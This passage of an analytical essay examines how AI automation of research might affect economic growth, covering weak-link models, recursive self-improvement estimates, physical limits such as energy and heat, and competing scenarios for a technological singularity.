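All this assumes that machines can do everything. But if a research project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of the work instantly, the project still takes ten days. Research therefore runs at most ten times faster, however good AI becomes at its part of the work.

| Share of research time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster than people | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
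|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Even a tenfold speed-up in research would raise growth only for a while. If technology grows by 1% a year and research starts running ten times faster, growth jumps to 10%, but then falls because the easier ideas run out sooner. With β at 3 and no further increase in research effort, growth is back at 1% after 30 years. By then, technology has reached about 2.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times without AI. Aghion and colleagues find the same pattern when every research task is essential. Automating a fixed share of the tasks raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged.

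Technology can keep growing if AI keeps automating research tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, researchers move to the remaining ones, so each of those gets more people even if the total number of researchers stays constant. Suppose research needs every task in a fixed proportion, and the share of tasks that require people falls by 3% a year, halving about every 23 years. Research effort then grows by 3% a year and, with β at 3, technology grows by 1%. If the number of researchers were shrinking by 0.5% a year, the share would have to fall by about 3.5% a year to keep that growth rate. Steady automation could therefore delay the Empty Planet outcome for a very long time without producing a singularity.

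### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to everything an economy produces. They call its tasks weak links, because the scarcest essential task limits total output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

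σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half if σ is 0.5. It would more than triple if σ is 0.75. The small effects therefore depend on σ being low, and economists can estimate σ only from past experience with less capable machines.

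Past experience suggests that weak links matter. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of US productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after that year, however much their existing machines improved. That figure looks much more solid than the automation data behind it, which came from asking ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic".

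Jones and Tonetti's forecasts add a loop in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some tasks do always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

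The slower forecast also depends on population growth. In its central version, the feedback is slightly too weak for a singularity, and income per person eventually grows 19 times as fast as population. Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1% a year, so income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. With a constant population, the same formula gives no long-run growth. AI that falls just short of producing a singularity would amplify the effect of population growth but not remove the need for it, so it would be little help once the world's population starts to shrink, which will probably happen this century.

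These numbers come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but the March draft gives 9.6%. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees that the effect on total growth will probably look modest for years, perhaps for a couple of decades. It also suggests that AI could speed up research on diseases such as cancer. Grinin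 and colleagues expect the next burst of innovation to begin in medicine.

### A loop inside AI research

Forecasts of much faster change usually start with software, because AI companies can automate their own research long before the rest of the economy is automated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this forecast. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

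Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two effects. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, matched to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

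They and Jones and Tonetti differ mainly on whether it will advance that fast. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, the feedback is about twice as strong as a singularity requires, but income still takes 40 years to become infinite because machines need that long to take over the last weak links.

Rising research effort alone doesn't settle the dispute. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, improvements can arrive faster even if each takes more work than the last, as long as enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. But parallel work has limits, which Epoch AI thinks could delay a singularity. A thousand copies of an AI system can test a thousand ideas at once, but none of them can build on an experiment before it has finished. This limit makes λ less than 1 in the equation for ideas.

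### Is the loop already strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculated how much AI would have to help its developers for that to happen.

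In their data, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both roughly tripled each year. A 1% increase in research effort therefore goes with about a 1% gain in efficiency, which implies that β is about equal to λ in AI research. Ideas there thus get harder to find much more slowly than in the US economy as a whole. Raising the index by one point requires about a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency, so each point must also raise research effort by about 15% to bring about the next.

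The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger.

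This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is Anthropic's own figure, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year, not threefold. All else equal, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably contribute more per point than the early ones.

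AI companies report a steep rise in their use of AI for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic says each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in a test of research decisions, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

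Most of these figures measure effort rather than discoveries. More research effort has not made US technology advance faster since the 1930s, so a jump in computing bills or lines of code is weak evidence of faster progress. The test of research decisions is more relevant, but Anthropic designed it and ran it on its own model.

An acceleration could also begin and then fade. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If a piece of software already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. AI might then improve rapidly at optimising code without becoming much better at most other work, and the effect on the economy would be small.

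In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists behind the calculation wrote that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Their caution is fair, given how uncertain the numbers are. The estimates suggest that the loop is not yet sustaining itself, but AI's contribution per point would need to rise by only about two-thirds to reach the threshold.

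### Which brakes AI would release

AI would most directly relieve the shortage of researchers. It could also reduce the burden of knowledge, because one system can draw on far more of what people know than any scientist can learn in a career. A company can also train a new model without waiting for a generation of scientists to retire. But Aghion and colleagues note that if the best ideas are already gone, better fishermen will not change "what is in the pond". AI might search much faster, but each discovery could still take more searching than the last.

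Experiments would still slow progress. Drug companies would have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment. Even AI research depends heavily on trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If companies could run many more AI researchers but not many more experiments, the additional researchers would spend much of their time waiting.

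Energy is another constraint that intelligence alone may not remove. Computers have improved enormously, but power plants, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of thermodynamics, have improved only modestly. Developers also need permission to build data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Adoption may take longer than invention. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that AI could speed up social change even without superintelligence, but that some feedback loops would take 5 to 20 years rather than a few months. Very rapid invention could also discourage investment. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models,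 machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If a new product is obsolete almost as soon as it appears, no firm can earn back what it pays those people, and innovation tapers off.

Some problems caused by complexity could get worse. If people have to check what AI produces, checking will limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose checking takes 10% of research time and is the only task AI can't speed up. If AI's designs are so complicated that they take twice as long to check, the maximum speed-up falls from ten times to five. Skipping the checks would avoid the delay but let more errors and security flaws through. Jones warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner while delaying its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

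People could also decide to slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration even if it were technically possible, but their equations don't include such decisions.

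## How a slowdown would change the date and shape of a singularity

A brake on technology could postpone or prevent a singularity. It could also leave the date almost unchanged but lower the speed or the level that technology reaches. A simple equation shows which brakes have which effects, though its numbers are illustrative and not a forecast.

### Brakes that move the date

Let *y* be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

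dy/dt = a × y^(1+ε)

Here *a* is today's growth rate and ε is the feedback strength. The percentage growth rate is a × y^ε, so with ε at 0.5, technology that is four times as advanced grows twice as fast. If growth starts at 2% a year, after *t* years it is

0.02/(1 − 0.02εt)

The formula reaches infinity when its denominator reaches zero, after 1/(0.02ε) years. That is 100 years if ε is 0.5, 200 if it is 0.25 and 500 if it is 0.1. If ε is zero or less, the formula never reaches infinity.

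Anything that slows all research equally lowers *a*, which delays the singularity but can't prevent it. For example, if an older workforce made 13% fewer discoveries, a wait of 100 years would become 115. If ideas get harder to find, ε falls instead. Halving ε doubles the wait, and reducing it to zero prevents the singularity.

A shrinking population can delay a singularity or prevent it. If research still needs people and their number falls by 0.5% a year, all future research adds up to 200 years of work at today's level, a finite total as in Jones's model. With ε at 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after 100 of those years of work, which the shrinking workforce takes 139 calendar years to complete. With ε at 0.25, reaching infinity would take all 200, which the workforce never quite completes. With ε at 0.1, technology levels off at about 165 times its present level.

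Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) gives figures for estimating ε in the recent past. World output grew by 5.9% a year around 1965 and by 3.5% around 2012, when it was about eight times as large. An ε of about −0.25 would produce that fall. The estimate reflects slower population growth as well as technology, and it covers a period when machines did little research, so it doesn't show what ε would be if AI did most of it.

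The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of explosive growth depend on whether one exponent lies just above or just below 1, which corresponds to ε being just above or below zero in the equation here. The objection is right about the distant future, but the two cases differ little at first. With ε at 0.05, growth rises from 2% to 2.2% over a century, and with ε at −0.05 it falls to 1.8%.

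A small error in ε can still move the date by centuries. If ε is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.5, the median date is 200 years away, but there is a 10% chance that the singularity is more than 1,000 years away, and the average wait is infinite. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a general version of this for improvements that arrive at random times. They also show that even if ε were known exactly, the likely error in the date would remain the same fraction of the time left, however close the date comes.

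For research on AI software, Li and colleagues borrow estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If AI did all the research, ε would be the difference, 0.39. If progress initially doubles about every 4.5 months, the formula then reaches infinity in less than 17 months. Li and colleagues stress that this is not a forecast. With the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, ε is near zero and the formula would give no date.

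### A ceiling changes the peak more than the date

Suppose now that technology cannot rise above some level *K*:

dy/dt = a × y^(1+ε) × (1 − y/K)

The last factor slows growth as *y* approaches *K*, as in a logistic curve. The percentage growth rate peaks when technology reaches ε/(1 + ε) of the ceiling, or one third when ε is 0.5. The table uses a ceiling 10,000 times today's level.

| Feedback strength | Years to infinity without a ceiling | Years to peak growth with the ceiling | Peak growth per year |
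|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 99 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 172 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 250 | 3.6% |
| 0 | Never | Growth is highest at the start | 2% |

In the first row, growth takes 80 years to climb from 2% to 10%, peaks near 77% in year 99, and is back at 2% by year 102. When growth starts to slow, two-thirds of all the technology that will ever exist is still to come, and nearly all of that arrives in the next three years.

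With ε still at 0.5, a ceiling of 100 puts the peak in year 88, at 7.7%. A ceiling of one million puts it just before year 100, at 770%. LePoire asks in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* how close a society can get to the singularity date before it slows down. In this model that depends on the ceiling, which can't be inferred from a date fitted to past growth. Two societies could be on the same curve today, with the same predicted date, and one could end up a hundred times more advanced than the other.

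Weaker feedback lowers the peak much more than it delays it. Halving ε from 0.5 to 0.25 postpones peak growth by 73 years and cuts its rate to a seventh. At ε = 0.1, the peak is so low that most people would not call it a singularity.

A limit on the speed of technological growth has a different effect from a limit on the level technology can reach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts a speed limit in AI research, because each new generation of systems takes some minimum time to build. Growth could then settle at a fast but constant percentage, and later flatten as technology neared its ceiling. If growth in the first row of the table could not exceed 10% a year, there would be no spike, and technology would get close to the same ceiling about 60 years after year 80, instead of about 20.

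### What would end a fast phase

The fast phase might run out of discoveries. Korotayev told IQ.HSE that the universe contains a limited amount of matter, and that physicists failed to find an endless series of new particles inside the known ones. This is a reasonable argument about fundamental physics, but inventors mostly combine things that already exist. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten parts from a set of 100. Most of these combinations would be useless, but nobody knows how many would be useful, so the limit on discoveries can't be calculated.

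Computers could keep improving for a long time before reaching physical limits. Center on Long-Term Risk cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated the most that one kilogram of matter could compute. If computing power kept doubling every two years, it would reach that limit in about 250 years. Ordinary machines are much closer to their limits. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, notes that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the best possible white light.

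Energy sets another limit. According to *Sustainability* (2007), if energy use grew by 2% a year, people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after 466 years, the Sun's entire output after 1,533 and the output of the Milky Way after 2,729. Growth could not continue at that rate for that long, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

Heat would become a problem on Earth early in this sequence, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, waste heat would equal the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun in roughly 400 years. The planet would warm until it radiated as much heat as it gained, and its surface would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards. Solar panels would add less heat, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the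 Earth anyway, but they can't supply more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun.

Moving into space would postpone these limits without restoring steady growth. Travellers spreading out in all directions at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. Its annual growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since they left, or 3% after a century, 2% after 150 years and 0.3% after a thousand. Slower ships would reach a smaller volume, but its growth rate would fall in the same way. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the moment when steady growth would require travel faster than light the "Asimov Limit".

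*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an argument by McInnes that a civilisation at this limit must either collapse or choose to restrain its growth. The geometry doesn't require either, because resources would keep increasing, though by a smaller percentage each year.

Karnofsky makes a similar argument about the whole economy in *This Can't Go On*. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply the economy by about 3 × 10^70. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reports some readers' reply that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials.

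Murphy answers this objection by supposing that energy and materials make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and that the economy as a whole keeps growing by 2.3% a year. Their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody could produce more, so one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Farming has already shrunk to about 1% of the US economy without this happening, but food production was growing at the time. Murphy's argument is persuasive about the size of the economy but weaker about technology, and he accepts that innovation could continue after economic growth ends.

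These limits are too distant to explain a slowdown today. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that they are very unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive growth this century. They would matter soon after such growth began. Lifeboat Foundation's *Thermodynamic limits to economic growth on Earth* reports an estimate that the economy on Earth could become at most 7,000 times larger if its energy use grew with it. That would take almost 450 years at 2% growth a year, but 34 years at 30%, the rate above which Davidson calls growth explosive. Karnofsky calculates that even with every atom in the galaxy available, an economy that doubled every year would run into limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20.

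### Which brake does what

The table applies the model to the brakes already discussed. "None" means that the formula no longer reaches infinity on any date.

| Brake | Date | Peak speed | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Later, or none | Lower | Unchanged |
| Fewer people, if research needs them | Later, or none | Lower | Lower if there is no date |
| Fewer discoveries by an older workforce | Slightly later | Slightly lower | Unchanged |
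| Upkeep of complexity | Little change if the costs come late | Lower | Lower |
| Slow adoption, slow experiments or tasks that need people | None | Capped | Unchanged, but reached later |
| Energy and heat | Little change | Lower | Capped |
| Speed of light | Little change | Little change | No cap, but ever slower growth |

The entries for complexity are the least certain. The burden of upkeep that Tainter describes would act as a ceiling, and would also delay the singularity if it were already heavy today. The burden of rapid change that LePoire describes would act as a speed limit.

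### A new acceleration after an old one

The equation assumes a single smooth curve, whereas Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted separate modes of steady growth (three in his preferred model) to two million years of world output.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Growth of the economy in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 480-fold |
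| Farming | 909 years | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 590-fold so far |

The economy doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson also compares the hunting economy's growth with the earlier growth of animal brains, which was about 150 times slower. If the next jump were as large as one of these, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

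If Hanson is right, a new mode of growth starts as a small part of the economy and grows at its own fast rate, so it barely affects total growth until shortly before it takes over. Decades of steady or slowing growth would then be no evidence against another acceleration. Roodman similarly says that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

Three jumps are a very small sample, and one of them compares economies with brains. The dates are also unreliable. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson trusts his growth rates more than the dates, but the rate for industry now looks wrong as well. The model puts the economy halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year. Actual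 growth was about 3.5% when the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in 2017, and it had been falling for decades.

Even if the economy in the new mode doubled only every two years, twenty doublings over 40 years would make it about a million times larger. Hanson therefore expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the jump.

### Five paths

| Path | Cause | Proponent | Date | What would count against it |
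|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown before any spike | Ideas get harder to find and population stops growing | Modis | Peak at about the present | World output grows by more than 6% a year for a decade |
| Delayed spike | A new growth mode, or innovation for an ageing population | Hanson; Korotayev | 2067 to 2120; about 2106 | No lasting acceleration by the 2130s |
| Spike, then plateau | AI takes over research until it meets a limit | Karnofsky | None stated | AI does nearly all research and growth still doesn't rise |
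| Repeated S-curves | New technologies replace exhausted ones | Kurzweil | Singularity in 2045 | Growth keeps falling while major new technologies spread |
| Decline | People use up resources and damage ecosystems | Murphy | Energy use may peak within decades | Energy use stays high long after fossil fuels run down |

Economic growth since the 1960s fits a slowdown that began before any spike. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a scenario in which world economic growth falls after 1965 as gradually as it had risen before, reaching 1.8% a year in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.5% in 2162. The record also fits a delayed spike, because Hanson and Korotayev both allow for a slow period first. Economic growth alone can't show which is correct until an acceleration either comes or fails to come.

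Automating research could provide an answer sooner. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely future, since growth has accelerated over history and AI could supply far more minds to do research. If AI took over most research and each improvement still came more slowly than the last, the path he expects would look much less likely, even if AI had made people richer. A burst of progress confined to software would not confirm that path, because weak links elsewhere in the economy could still limit growth.

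US research productivity kept falling even as new fields opened, which is some evidence against Kurzweil's view that repeated S-curves sustain progress. He could reply that AI is a bigger change than any earlier technology, but his forecast would then depend on AI rather than on a general law that new technologies replace old ones.

Decline is the only path on which people lose much of what they have. Murphy argues that the damage appears only after a delay, so people can exceed what the Earth can sustain before they notice. His evidence that ecosystems are deteriorating is stronger than his case for an early peak in energy use. The Earth receives thousands of times more solar power than people now use, so an energy shortage would come from building too few panels, power lines and batteries, or from lacking the materials to make them.

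An early slowdown could also prevent a later spike. One explanation Hanson gives for the jumps between growth modes is that each new mode requires an economy of some minimum size. If the next mode requires an economy much larger than today's, and the world economy starts to shrink before it reaches that size, the jump could not happen until growth resumed.
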